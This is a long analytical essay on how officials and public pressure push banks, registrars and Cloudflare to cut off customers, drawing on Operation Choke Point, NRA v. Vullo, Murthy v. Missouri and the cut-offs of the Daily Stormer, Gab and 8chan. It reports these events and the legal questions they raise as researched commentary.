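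Lawful businesses were affected too. In 2011, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, published a list of "high-risk" merchants. The list included payday loans, firearms, pornography and "racist materials" alongside Ponzi schemes. It appeared in the Justice Department's subpoenas, according to the Arizona Daily Independent's *FDIC ignored public, Congress finally acts on ‘Operation Choke Point’*. Payday lenders, gun dealers and some performers in pornography said banks had closed their accounts. According to American Banker's *FDIC Still Facing Heat Despite Efforts to Calm Choke Point Waters*, Justice Department officials did not regard the lawful lenders' losses as their problem. In early 2013, the FDIC told an Ohio bank that doing business with payday lenders was generally unacceptable.

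Official reviews disagreed about how much the FDIC was to blame. The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation’s (FDIC) Involvement in ‘Operation Choke Point’* (2014) concluded that the agency had targeted legal industries. FDIC officials had discussed how to make sure bankers would see the list and "get the message", and some senior officials disliked payday lending for personal reasons. The committee, then controlled by Republicans, had already called the operation an abuse of the Justice Department's authority.

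The FDIC's own inspector general was milder, finding that the agency's role was "inconsequential" though some officials had departed from written policy on risky customers, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Role ‘Inconsequential’ to Operation Choke Point* (2015). This verdict covered only the FDIC's part in the Justice Department's programme. American Banker's *FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point Inconsequential, Watchdog Finds* reported that the same audit found the FDIC had pressed several banks especially hard to stop offering loans against expected tax refunds, which were not on its list. The inspector general considered this within the agency's authority but wanted to look further into how staff had done it. So the FDIC could apparently pressure banks into dropping a lawful product through ordinary supervision, without help from prosecutors.

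The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014. It later accepted that banks cannot detect every illicit payment, but JD Supra's *FDIC Eases Stance on Bank Relationships* warned payday lenders not to assume that banks would take them back. The Justice Department told Congress in August 2017 that the operation was over, and the FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders in 2019. A 2025 presidential order on fair access to banking still cited the episode.

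### The rule in NRA v. Vullo

Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In 2017 she began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, offered its members. The NRA concedes that some of it was illegal because it covered intentional crimes. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London. According to the NRA, she told them she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she wrote to the banks and insurers she regulated, urging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's cut ties with the NRA in May.

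In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Someone who sues over government pressure on a third party must make a plausible case that a reasonable person could have taken the official's behaviour as "a threat of adverse government action", made to silence the person suing or to punish them for what they had said. The principle dates from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecutions.

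Courts usually consider four things:

- the official's wording and tone
- the official's power over the company
- whether the company took the message as a threat
- whether the message referred to bad consequences

No single factor is decisive, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, warned lower courts against treating the factors as more than guideposts. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to punish them. Vullo could not defend herself by showing that the insurance was illegal, or that she had acted only against business dealings and not speech. One reason officials go through intermediaries, the Supreme Court said, is that intermediaries usually care less about the speaker's message than the speaker does, and so are less willing to anger a regulator over it.

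Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed but cautioned that enforcing any law involves coercion, so a court must also ask how the pressure on the company harmed the plaintiff's speech. Frightening a printer stops a magazine from being published, whereas losing an insurer affects a group's speech much less directly.

That distinction helped Vullo when the case went back to the lower court. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier decisions had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The judges found that no decision before 2024 had clearly established this for pressure on a business partner that did not itself carry the speech. They distinguished Backpage's case because Dart had stopped people from buying ads, which restricted speech more directly. They added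 that Vullo could hardly have been expected to see a violation in 2018 when their own court saw none in 2022. The Supreme Court refused to hear the NRA's appeal on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

The NRA won on the principle but got no damages from Vullo, and no trial tested its account of the Lloyd's meeting. An official who did the same thing now would have a harder time claiming immunity, because Vullo's immunity rested on a gap in the law that the 2024 ruling has filled. Websites should have the clearest claim when an official threatens their host or reverse proxy, because those services carry the speech itself. Processing a site's donations probably falls somewhere between processing Backpage's ad payments and insuring the NRA in how closely it is tied to speech.

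### Why the site may have no case

Four weeks after the Vullo ruling, the Supreme Court made such suits harder to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts. The court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing to seek an injunction, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. It did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

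Standing is the right to bring a case. According to National Review's summary of the majority opinion, the plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk of injury in the near future, trace that injury to an official they were suing, and show that an injunction would remedy it. Howe reported in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* that the majority saw no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions. Midpage's *Murthy v. Missouri* adds that the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had often acted before officials wrote to them. Sperry (2024) argues in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* that the ruling made "backdoor censorship" a lot harder to challenge.

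A site that has lost its card payments faces the same difficulties. A card network can nearly always say that it was protecting its brand, which its rules allow. Since an injunction only governs future conduct, the site also has to show that the official will keep up the pressure, or that the network would take it back if the pressure stopped. In 2015, Tharp doubted that Visa and Mastercard would return to Backpage whatever a court ordered Dart to do. Backpage might still have had standing after *Murthy*, because it had evidence that few sites will have. Dart's letter named Backpage, the networks left within two days, and Dart was still trying to block its other ways of being paid.

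A plaintiff who sues for damages doesn't have to predict what will happen in the future, but the official can then claim immunity. The Supreme Court has made it nearly impossible to win damages from federal officials for First Amendment violations.

### A senator telephones a processor

Suppose a senator calls the head of a payment processor and says that a site publishing leaked police files is a disgrace and that a decent company would drop it. This is persuasion, however angry the senator sounds. It probably remains persuasion if the senator promises to say the same on television, because officials may criticise a company in public.

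If the senator adds that money-laundering law applies to processors too, and asks for the name of someone the Senate office can call by Friday, the letter is close to Dart's. It becomes more coercive if the senator mentions having spoken to the Justice Department, because the processor would then have reason to expect an investigation. An offer could also be coercive. For example, if the senator chaired the committee examining the processor's fees and suggested that the inquiry could wait if the site were gone, that would be much the same bargain that Vullo allegedly offered Lloyd's.

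The senator's position also matters. A single senator cannot fine or prosecute anyone, and a federal appeals court gave this weight in 2023 when it held that Senator Elizabeth Warren had probably not coerced Amazon by writing to complain about a book on covid. A committee chair has more power, but a chair's words or actions still amount to coercion only if a reasonable listener would take them as a threat. Based on what is documented, the question Lieberman's staff asked Amazon about WikiLeaks in 2010 would not meet that test.

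The processor's reaction would help a court to interpret the call. An internal message at the processor about "blackmail" would help the site, while evidence that the processor had already planned a month earlier to drop the site would help the senator. But the site did not take part in the call and may never learn that it happened. Backpage could quote a letter, a strategy memo and several emails, whereas a careful senator who only telephones may leave nothing in writing.

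## The Daily Stormer loses its domain names and Cloudflare's protection, 2017

The Daily Stormer lost its domain name and Cloudflare's protection within four days in August 2017, apparently without any request from an American official. Andrew Anglin had founded the neo-Nazi site in 2013 and named it after the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. After a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, the site mocked a woman who had died there, and the companies that served it came under heavy public criticism.

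The site could not use the rule that had protected Backpage because there was no official to sue. A contract claim also looked weak because, according to Justia Verdict (2017), the registrars GoDaddy and Google had acted within their terms of service, and a court was very unlikely to strike those terms down.

### Cloudflare before Charlottesville

In August 2013 a technology magazine, The Kernel, asked Cloudflare why it served a site that the magazine linked to terrorism. Cloudflare (2013) published Prince's answers with the site's name removed. "A website is speech. It is not a bomb," he wrote. He thought it would be "creepy" for Cloudflare to monitor what passed through its network. He said he would obey a valid court order, but no law enforcement agency had ever asked him to drop the site. When asked whether he would change his mind if such a site led to the injury or death of a relative,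 Prince said no. He mentioned a hacker who had broken into his email and then described the break-in on a website that Cloudflare protected, and whom Cloudflare had kept as a customer.

Prince also argued that cutting off a site would achieve little, since its material would stay online and the site would only become slower and easier to attack. By August 2017 he no longer relied on this argument, because attacks had become much larger. Cloudflare's share of web requests had also grown, from about 4% in 2013 to about 10%.

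Cloudflare's critics had become louder by then. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks American hate groups, counted 48 hate sites on Cloudflare's network. Doug Kramer, Cloudflare's general counsel, told the investigative news organisation ProPublica that such "edge cases" were easy to find among 6 million customers. If each of the 48 sites were a separate customer, they would be one in 125,000 of the total.

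That answer did not address ProPublica's main finding, that Cloudflare sent The Daily Stormer the names and email addresses of people who complained about the site. Cloudflare's complaint form said it would notify the site's owner, but most of the people ProPublica reached had not realised that this included their details. Anglin had promised in a post to "take revenge" on people who reported him. Scott Ernest, who had complained about the site's treatment of a woman in Whitefish, Montana, received about two dozen abusive emails and calls.

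Kramer defended passing on complainants' details as "base constitutional law that people can face their accusers". But that right belongs to defendants in criminal trials, and Anglin was a Cloudflare customer who paid $200 a month, according to posts on his site. Rackspace and GoDaddy told ProPublica that they would not pass on such details. Cloudflare changed its reporting system soon after ProPublica's article came out.

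### GoDaddy and Google drop the domain

The Daily Stormer had promoted the Charlottesville rally, which took place on 12 August 2017. A man drove his car into counter-protesters, killing Heather Heyer and injuring 19 others. The next day Anglin published a post that insulted Heyer's appearance and said most people were glad she was dead.

Amy Siskind, a women's rights advocate, sent the post to GoDaddy on Twitter and asked others to share her message if they wanted the site banned. Wyoming Public Media (2017) reported that more than 6,500 people did. Late that night, GoDaddy replied that the site had 24 hours to move its domain to another provider.

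GoDaddy was only the site's registrar, though Siskind had written that it hosted the site. Its spokesman, Dan Race, pointed this out to Mairs and Kunzelman (2017), in *GoDaddy boots neo-Nazi site after post on protest violence*. Race also said that publishing such an article straight after a killing could incite more violence and so broke the company's terms. GoDaddy's contract did not have to meet the much narrower definition of incitement in US law, which covers only speech that is meant to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to do so. The site had been organising harassment campaigns for years, so the post and the public outcry over it probably explain the timing of GoDaddy's decision better than a sudden discovery of what the site was like.

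Andrew Auernheimer, a hacker who wrote for the site and ran its technical side, said GoDaddy had not contacted the site to explain. He said, "If we need a new domain, we'll get a new domain."

By Monday the site had moved dailystormer.com to Google's registrar. Google announced the same day that it was cancelling the registration for a breach of its terms, so the site had lost two registrars in less than 24 hours. But InternetNews.me checked the public record after the announcement and found the name still active at Google and the site still online.

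Google then suspended the name with the clientHold code. This was harsher than GoDaddy's notice, which had let the site take its name to another registrar. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that Google had "effectively" taken the domain, since the hold prevented the site from transferring it. ClientHold alone does not block a transfer, so if the EFF was right that the site couldn't move the name, Google must also have locked it or refused to release it.

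Tucows, a Canadian company, withdrew a smaller service, which kept the owner's contact details out of the public registration record. One of its partner registrars had applied the service automatically. According to InternetNews.me, Tucows also cited incitement to violence.

It is unclear whether anyone made a specific demand of Google or Tucows, and they may not have needed one. InternetNews.me's *Daily Stormer Back Online Using a .Ru Domain* (2017) described any technology company that served the site by that point as getting "a severe beating" in the media.

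On Tuesday the site moved to Tor, a network that hides where its users and sites are. Registrars don't issue Tor's .onion addresses, so they can't suspend them, but readers need a special browser to open them. By Wednesday 16 August the site was back on the open web at a Russian .ru address. Cloudflare still supplied its DNS and protected it from attacks.

### Cloudflare ends its service

Cloudflare dropped both services that Wednesday without announcing a notice period, and took steps to stop the site from signing up again. According to Prince, hackers had been the first to ask for this, telling Cloudflare, "Get out of the way so we can DDoS this site off the Internet." Cloudflare's decision gave them what they had asked for, though Prince did not say he had acted for them, and he called it a perversion of justice for attackers to decide what stays online.

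Business Insider's *Cloudflare CEO* reported that attackers took the site down as soon as Cloudflare stopped protecting it. The site may have become unreachable even without an attack, because Cloudflare had also just stopped providing its DNS. BuzzFeed News' *The Daily Stormer Has Already Been Kicked Off Its New Russian Host* reported that by early that afternoon, people who tried the .ru address got the error "DNS address not found". That error points to a DNS problem, whereas a flood of traffic at a web server usually causes slow pages or failed connections.

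The same error appears when a registrar has suspended the name. Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, asked the registrar Ru-Center to suspend it because the site promoted neo-Nazi ideology, and Ru-Center complied. Roskomnadzor's head, Alexander Zharov, said the agency had the legal power to do this. Auernheimer told The Washington Times (2017) that the site had expected to lose the name, but that "it made a nice troll."

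### Prince's two explanations

In his post, Prince wrote that the "tipping point" came when the people behind the site claimed that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology. He said Cloudflare had stayed neutral for years but could not remain neutral after that claim.

His email to staff the same day was very different. "Let me be clear: this was an arbitrary decision," he wrote. He said he had woken up in a bad mood and told his legal team that Cloudflare would drop the site, although he and his senior staff had discussed a different plan the day before. His reason was that "the people behind the Daily Stormer are assholes and I'd had enough". He asked employees not to discuss it outside the company, but Gizmodo published the whole email before his public post appeared.

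Both accounts could be true. Prince also told Gizmodo that the site's operators had been "bragging on their bulletin boards" that Cloudflare was one of them. He told Mashable, according to Verdict's summary of the interview, that this was the final straw and that he had seen it when he woke up that morning. The claim may have put him in the bad mood. The email is probably the better guide to how he decided, since he had nothing to gain from calling himself arbitrary. The public post leaves out that he changed his mind overnight, and it presents his decision as one the company was forced to make.

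ProPublica had reported a similar claim in its article before Charlottesville. In a post, Auernheimer said he had personal relationships with people at Cloudflare, who had assured him that the company would protect the site, including by refusing to give data to European courts. Cloudflare acknowledged that at least one senior official had "chatted with him on occasion" and had explained its opposition to censorship. A former employee, Ryan Lackey, said he had given Auernheimer technical advice as a friend. None of this suggests that Cloudflare sympathised with Nazis, and Lackey said he did not condone much of what Auernheimer did. But Cloudflare had faced embarrassing claims of friendship before and had kept the site as a customer.

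By August there had been a killing, and several other companies had already dropped the site. If Cloudflare did the same, it would lose a customer worth $2,400 a year. Prince told Gizmodo that he could not have a public conversation about who should police content "with people calling us Nazis", so the damage to Cloudflare's reputation was part of his reasoning, even if no particular critic changed his mind.

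That December, Prince told Axios that he would do the same again, because "we needed to provoke the conversation" about the proper role of companies like his (*Why Cloudflare's CEO took down The Daily Stormer*, 2017). He had already mentioned the need for that conversation in the August email, but this explanation makes the decision sound much more deliberate than he had described it at the time.

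### Prince's case against his own decision

Most of Prince's public post argues that he should not have been able to do what he had just done. He based this argument mainly on due process rather than free speech, because he thought people in nearly every country accepted due process. He meant that people who use a system should be able to know its rules, and that decisions under those rules should be public and not arbitrary. He wrote that courts and legislators, unlike companies, have the political legitimacy to decide what to restrict.

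Cloudflare's decision was public, but it failed the rest of this test. Cloudflare had no published rule against customers claiming that the company agreed with them. The site had no chance to respond before losing its protection and no one to appeal to afterwards.

Prince's second argument was that, without an agreed framework, a few companies would largely decide what could be online. He expected that anyone publishing online would soon need a giant network such as Cloudflare, Google or Amazon, if they did not already. In the Axios interview he added that 99.999% of the 2.8 billion people who used Cloudflare's network each month did not know they were using it, so they could hardly object to its decisions or take their business elsewhere.

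Prince also worried about Cloudflare's transparency reports, which said the company had never "terminated a customer or taken down content due to political pressure". This was one of four statements about things Cloudflare had never done, known as warrant canaries. If a company is forced to break one, it can remove the statement, which alerts readers even if the company isn't allowed to explain why. Prince expected a long internal debate about whether to keep this one. He thought it would now be "a little bit harder" to resist a government that wanted a site taken down.

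### What happened to the pledge

Whether Cloudflare had broken its promise depends on what counts as political pressure. No government had asked it to drop the site, and the first requests came from hackers. But the wider pressure arose from a bitter national argument about race and the far right. Business Insider reported the cut-off as the first time Cloudflare had given in to political pressure.

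Cloudflare kept the pledge but added an asterisk, with a note about the Daily Stormer debate and the criticism the company had received. It spent the next year and a half consulting hundreds of experts and organisations, some of whom congratulated it while others criticised it. In its February 2019 review, Cloudflare said employees had received threats both for serving the site and for dropping it.

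In August 2019 Cloudflare dropped the forum 8chan without the kind of outside ruling it had said it wanted, and in December it removed the pledge. In its *First Half 2019 Transparency Report and an Update on a Warrant Canary* (2019), the company said it could have argued that dropping a lawless customer was not giving in to political pressure, "but that seems wrong". It no longer wanted to rule out something it might feel obliged to do again.

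Cloudflare promised instead to report any termination that people could view as a response to political pressure. This is a weaker commitment than the old pledge, which gave Cloudflare a reason to refuse. The new one only requires it to tell the public afterwards, and Cloudflare decides which cases qualify.

Cloudflare (2026) lists six things that the company had never done as of 14 July 2026, such as handing over encryption keys or altering customers' content at the request of a third party. It says it would "exhaust all legal remedies" before complying with a request to do any of them. The list still does not include dropping a customer under political pressure, which the company's old pledge had covered.

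### The EFF's objection

On 17 August three EFF staff members, including executive director Cindy Cohn, called the actions of GoDaddy, Google and Cloudflare "dangerous", according to Volz (2017) in *digital rights group slams tech firms for barring neo-Nazis*. Without defending the site's views, they argued that any method of silencing neo-Nazis "will soon be used against others". They recalled attempts to suppress the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and noted that some people already wanted to classify Black Lives Matter as a hate group. The EFF also recommended that companies that remove content adopt procedures for catching mistakes, according to the Benton Institute's *Fighting Neo-Nazis and the Future of Free Expression*.

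The EFF later backed this up with cases it had handled over the previous decade. In one, the US Chamber of Commerce complained about a parody site by the activist group The Yes Men. The site's small host refused to remove it, so Hurricane Electric, which connected the host to the internet, disconnected the host, and hundreds of unrelated websites went offline for a time. In another case, Microsoft complained about one document on Cryptome, a large archive of leaked and official papers, and the host took down the whole archive because it could not remove just that file. According to the EFF, such companies "merely react to where the pressure is greatest", or to their own business interests.

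These cases suggest that the EFF's worry was more than speculation. Large corporations had already been using the same method against activists for years, which weakens the idea that The Daily Stormer set the precedent. The 2017 case was new in that companies acted openly and many people cheered.

Morris (2017), in *Daily Stormer Takedown Is ‘Dangerous’ for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation*, reported that the EFF also worried that registrars and security services often have few competitors. This concern applies much more to Cloudflare than to registrars. Keller (2017), in *The Daily Stormer, Online Speech, and Internet Registrars*, pointed out that registrars have plenty of competition, so it is less harmful when one refuses a customer. She was unsure what to expect of registrars, but predicted that they would take down lawful and important sites in response to complaints,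 because most are too small to examine disputed speech carefully.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group, studied the terms of more than 2,300 registrars that autumn. About 59% had a clause against immoral uses of a domain or an equivalent clause, and more than 900 had neither. Judging by these terms alone, The Daily Stormer had hundreds of registrars to choose from.

The first few registrars The Daily Stormer tried all faced the same public anger. Richard Kirkendall, the chief executive of one of them, Namecheap, gave the frankest account. He believed that the site had incited violence and that his decision to drop it would hold up in court, but he still did not think a registrar should be the one deciding. He wrote that registrars should ideally stay neutral whatever the public thinks, but that "this cannot happen in reality". Having many registrars to choose from gives a site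 limited protection if each one expects to be the next target of public anger.

### The replies

Some of the people who wanted the site gone did not want the government to ban it. A few months before Charlottesville, Jonathan Vick of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, accepted that Anglin had a right to publish. But he told ProPublica that critics had rights too: "You should be able to respond to everybody in the chain." On this view, asking a company to drop a customer is also free speech. Vick was particularly troubled that Anglin was paying Cloudflare rather than using its free service.

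A stronger reply is that the site did more than express opinions. Anglin had published personal information about the family of Tanya Gersh, a Jewish estate agent in Whitefish, and his readers bombarded them with threats. Gersh sued him in April 2017. Prince preferred this kind of legal process, but it did nothing to stop the site in the meantime. Nearly 2,000 supporters gave more than $152,000 towards Anglin's legal costs. People who complained to Cloudflare instead risked becoming targets themselves. Prince's idea of due process would have protected the site from an arbitrary decision, but it offered very little to the people the site was attacking.

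Cutting off the whole site was nevertheless a crude response to harassment. Neither GoDaddy nor Prince gave the harassment campaigns as the reason. If they had, they could have pointed to a conduct rule that would apply to other customers, which would have answered at least some of the EFF's concerns. The ADL has continued to criticize Cloudflare, and has since tied users of WatchPeopleDie, a gore forum on Cloudflare's network, to at least six violent attacks that killed 12 people.

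### Where the site went next

The Daily Stormer returned to the open web several times, usually not for long. On Friday 18 August it registered a name with Namecheap and lost it within hours, SiliconANGLE (2017) reported. At the end of the month it briefly used an Albanian address, which drew the attention of Albania's government, according to The Washington Times (2017). An Austrian address from about the same time lasted until 11 September. Austrian politicians reported it, and nic.at, the registry for Austrian names, removed it, according to *Austria domain registry rejects US neo-Nazi website* (2017). Anglin said four domain companies had refused to serve the site by then.

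WikiLeaks had recovered much faster in 2010, with help from political allies and a Twitter account where it could announce its new address. The Daily Stormer had a harder time telling readers where it had moved because Twitter and Facebook suspended its accounts in August 2017. It also had few allies willing to openly provide it with services, and many governments had their own reasons to dislike it.

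The Daily Stormer replaced Cloudflare with BitMitigate, a security company that software developer Nicholas Lim had founded in 2017. Epik, a registrar that served several far-right sites, bought BitMitigate in 2019. But BitMitigate rented its infrastructure from Voxility, which cut it off that August for protecting 8chan, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A small provider willing to protect such sites may depend on a larger company that can cut it off for doing so.

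The Daily Stormer went offline again in September 2019, although readers could still reach it through Tor. It closed in April 2026, almost nine years after Cloudflare dropped it. The cut-offs made the site harder to find and more expensive to run, but did not destroy it.

It is difficult to say how many readers the Daily Stormer lost because of the cut-offs, since there seems to be no reliable count from before or after them. SPLC (2019) wrote that the site overtook the older forum Stormfront in 2017 to become the most-read hate site in the world, but a ranking for the whole year does not separate the months before Charlottesville from the months after. The need for a special browser must have kept many casual readers away while the site was only on Tor, but the publicity may have brought in others whenever the site returned.

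### Did authoritarian governments quote Prince?

Prince predicted in 2017 that governments would find it easier to demand cut-offs, and five years later he said this had happened. In August 2022, while campaigners were pressing Cloudflare to drop Kiwi Farms, he and the company's head of policy, Alissa Starzak, argued in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that Cloudflare should never have held this power over security services. They wrote that the Daily Stormer and 8chan decisions were followed by "a dramatic increase" in attempts by authoritarian regimes to make Cloudflare drop human rights organisations, and that the regimes often quoted Cloudflare's own justification.

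They did not name any government or say how many requests there had been, before or after, or whether Cloudflare had agreed to any of them. The company appears never to have published the number, although it issues transparency reports twice a year on the requests it receives from governments and others.

The claim is believable up to a point. An official who wants a site gone would naturally cite the company's past decisions, and Cloudflare may have kept the details private to protect the organisations involved. But in its February 2019 review, Cloudflare discussed governments' growing wish to clean up the internet without mentioning any such requests. It didn't mention them that December either, when it explained why it could no longer keep a pledge about political pressure. By 2022 the claim also helped Cloudflare justify its refusal to drop another notorious site. Some governments probably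 did quote Prince's words back to him, but Cloudflare is the only source for the claim that the increase was dramatic.

In late 2017 Ajit Pai, the chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, quoted a post by Prince about the dangers of gatekeepers. Pai was about to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites, and he argued that companies like Google and Facebook were a bigger threat to an open internet than the providers were. Prince told Axios that he didn't disagree about the danger, but he opposed the repeal.

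## Gab, 8chan and Parler, 2018–2021

Unlike the Daily Stormer, whose editor chose what it published, Gab, 8chan and Parler published whatever their users posted. Each lost its suppliers after some of its users took part in an act of violence. A company that dropped one of these sites therefore also took down many harmless posts by other people. It also needed a different justification, because the site's owner had not written the offending material. The companies mostly blamed the owners for failing to moderate, meaning to remove posts that broke the law or the rules.

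### Gab

Gab was a social network with up to 800,000 users and much looser rules than Facebook or Twitter. On 27 October 2018, a gunman killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. The suspect, Robert Bowers, had filled his Gab profile with antisemitic messages and posted the last one shortly before the attack.

PayPal closed Gab's account that day. Gizmodo reported that Stripe, another payment processor, suspended transfers to Gab's bank "effective immediately". Gab's host, Joyent, gave the site until 9 a.m. on Monday. GoDaddy gave Gab 24 hours to move its domain name, the same notice it had given The Daily Stormer. In *goes offline after Pittsburgh synagogue shooting* (Hunnicutt and Dave, 2018), a GoDaddy spokesman said the site hosted content that "promotes and encourages violence against people".

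Gab went offline on a Sunday and came back a week later, on 4 November 2018, according to Robertson (2018) in *Gab is back online after being banned by GoDaddy, PayPal, and more*. Gab had trouble with suppliers before the shooting. Robertson noted that Stripe had frozen its account once before, over adult content. Morris (2018), in *Gab, Social Network and Lightning Rod for Controversy, Is Back Online*, reported that Apple and Google already kept Gab's app out of their stores and that Microsoft had threatened that summer to stop hosting the site. Gab complained of a double standard. Twitter had stayed online even though a man suspected of mailing bombs had made threats there, which Twitter left up after a user reported one.

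Epik, a small registrar near Seattle, rescued Gab by taking it on as a customer. Epik's founder, Rob Monster, had approached Gab himself, according to Domain Name Wire, and he called what other registrars had done "digital censorship". Within days, Pennsylvania's attorney general, Josh Shapiro, subpoenaed Epik for all its communications with Gab, information about the people who worked there and any complaints it had received. NPR's *Gab Server Subpoenaed By Pennsylvania Attorney General* (2018) reported that Epik's decision to serve Gab had triggered the investigation.

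The subpoena from Shapiro's office legally required Epik to hand over records, not to cut Gab off. It still made serving Gab more trouble than refusing it, though Epik kept Gab as a customer. Shapiro's office would not say what it was investigating, so it is hard to tell whether it meant to discourage Epik from serving Gab.

### Three attacks and one forum

Fredrick Brennan started 8chan in 2013 as an anonymous forum with fewer rules than 4chan, which was known for having few. By 2019 Jim Watkins owned the site and his son Ron ran it. Brennan wanted it closed by then.

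Three gunmen announced their attacks on 8chan within five months. In March 2019 the man who killed 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, posted a farewell to the site's users with links to his manifesto and a live Facebook video. In April a man attacked a synagogue in Poway, California, after posting a manifesto that called Christchurch a "catalyst". On 3 August a gunman killed more than 20 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. He had posted on 8chan about 20 minutes before the shooting, according to *Cloudflare Ditches 8chan. What Happens Now?* (Newman, 2019). He too named the Christchurch manifesto as a main influence, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats.

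### Cloudflare changes its mind in a day

Cloudflare spent most of Sunday 4 August defending its decision to keep protecting 8chan from DDoS attacks. Albanesius reports in *After Shootings, Cloudflare Pulls Plug on 8chan* that Prince told The Guardian the company had a "moral obligation" to keep the forum online, partly because this helped the police to watch for threats. Doug Kramer, the general counsel, told reporters that Cloudflare was "largely a neutral utility service".

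Kevin Roose of The New York Times spoke to Prince twice that day. In the early afternoon Prince sounded torn. Banning 8chan "would make our lives a lot easier", he said, but it would make hate groups harder to police. Hours later he called back to say he had decided to ban the site. He announced the decision shortly before 7 p.m. Pacific time and ended the service at midnight, which gave 8chan about five hours' notice.

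Nobody seems to have learned anything new about 8chan between the two calls, but the pressure on Cloudflare grew. More people were urging it to act, its employees disagreed among themselves, and The New York Times published a front-page interview in which Brennan said the forum should close. HuffPost noted that Prince reversed himself shortly after that interview. None of these accounts mentions a request from an official.

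Prince's worry about the police had some basis. In an interview with Fortune (2019), he recalled consulting the US government about customers on sanctions lists. Some of the people he asked preferred that Cloudflare keep those customers, because it obeyed valid court orders and some foreign rivals did not. But this argument had not changed between noon and ten that night.

Prince was unusually open in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* about what Cloudflare gained. He wrote that removing the forum "takes heat off of us" but does nothing about why hateful sites persist, and that "we've solved our own problem, but we haven't solved the Internet's". He expected 8chan to return through a competitor, as The Daily Stormer had. Prince gave the shootings as his reason, and these remarks don't show that Cloudflare acted to escape criticism. But he had defended the forum that morning, after the shootings,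 so the criticism probably explains the timing.

### Testing "lawless by design"

Cloudflare now had something like a rule, which was to cut off platforms that "directly inspire tragic events and are lawless by design". This was an improvement on 2017, when Prince had called his own decision arbitrary, because outsiders could at least argue about whether a site met the two conditions.

The meaning of "lawless" is less clear. Prince conceded that 8chan might not have broken "the letter of the law". The forum did have rules, since a notice on it said that administrators would delete material illegal in the United States. The Independent reported that Jim Watkins claimed 8chan had responded every time the police asked about a threat. According to Domain Name Wire, Monster looked at the forum the next day and wrote that "the Chans are not lawless and do have moderation".

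Prince seems to have meant that the owners did the legal minimum and treated complaints with contempt. He told Roose that they ignored complaints and sometimes used them against the people who had sent them. (Cloudflare had not helped here. Verdict reported that when people complained about images of child abuse on 8chan, Cloudflare passed the complaints to the forum's administrators along with the sender's identity.)

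On this reading the rule separates 8chan from Facebook quite well. Facebook had carried the Christchurch killer's live video, but it employs moderators and tries to remove such things. Other sites are harder to place:

- **Gab.** One of its users had committed a massacre. It had a policy against threats and suspended Bowers's account, yet its chief executive, Andrew Torba, told NPR that he saw no direct threat in the final post, as Bach (2018), in *Gab, the ‘Free Speech’ Network Used by Pittsburgh Shooting Suspect*, reported. Whether that is lawless by design is anyone's guess.
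- **8chan itself in May 2019.** After Christchurch and Poway the forum was no better moderated than it would be in August, and Cloudflare kept it. The rule does not say why two attacks were too few.
- **The Daily Stormer.** Prince's post described it as another platform designed to be "lawless and unmoderated". But it had an editor, and Prince had given quite different reasons for dropping it in 2017.
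- **An LGBT group in a country that bans the promotion of homosexuality.** Prince raised this case himself. He feared that a repressive government would call such a group lawless and cite 8chan as the precedent.

Cloudflare would also have to find out how each forum handles complaints, and it served more than 19 million internet properties. Prince made a more basic objection in his post, writing that a website's visitors never see a conduit such as Cloudflare, so it cannot apply its policies openly and consistently. If he is right, rewording the rule would not have fixed it. He admitted that Cloudflare had not yet defined a policy it could enforce consistently.

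The analyst Ben Thompson defended the decision in Stratechery's *A Framework for Moderation*. He argued that infrastructure companies should normally ask only whether a site is legal, but should serve as a backstop when a platform refuses to do its job. The case for the decision depended on the combination of two things Prince had told him, that three mass shootings had drawn on 8chan and that the forum had promoted the material internally instead of responding to the problem.

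That is a decent reason to drop 8chan, but it still leaves one company to judge when a platform has refused to moderate. Thompson accepted that no bright line exists. In August 2019, a forum owner could learn from the rule that visible moderation after an attack would help, but not how much moderation Cloudflare would want. The Kiwi Farms case in 2022 showed that the rule had settled little.

### What Cloudflare told investors

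On 15 August, eleven days after the announcement, Cloudflare filed to sell shares to the public. The filing, which had to warn investors about business risks, named both 8chan and The Daily Stormer. Such customers had caused "significant adverse political, business, and reputational consequences", according to Fortune's *Cloudflare Files for IPO Citing Publicity Over 8chan as Risk* (2019).

Cloudflare also said in the filing that it knew of potential customers who had stayed away because it had cut sites off. CyberScoop quoted a passage about others who had stayed away at least partly because of the sites Cloudflare served. Neither passage gives the size of the losses, so they don't show whether dropping sites or keeping them was worse for business.

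Some critics on Twitter immediately guessed that Cloudflare had dropped 8chan to protect its share sale, but no document or statement confirms this. The motive is plausible, since the company had lost $37 million in the first half of the year and was about to seek money from public investors. But Cloudflare was already preparing the sale on Sunday morning, when Prince was still defending the forum, so the sale alone cannot explain why he changed his mind between two phone calls. It may have made Cloudflare more sensitive to criticism as the day went on.

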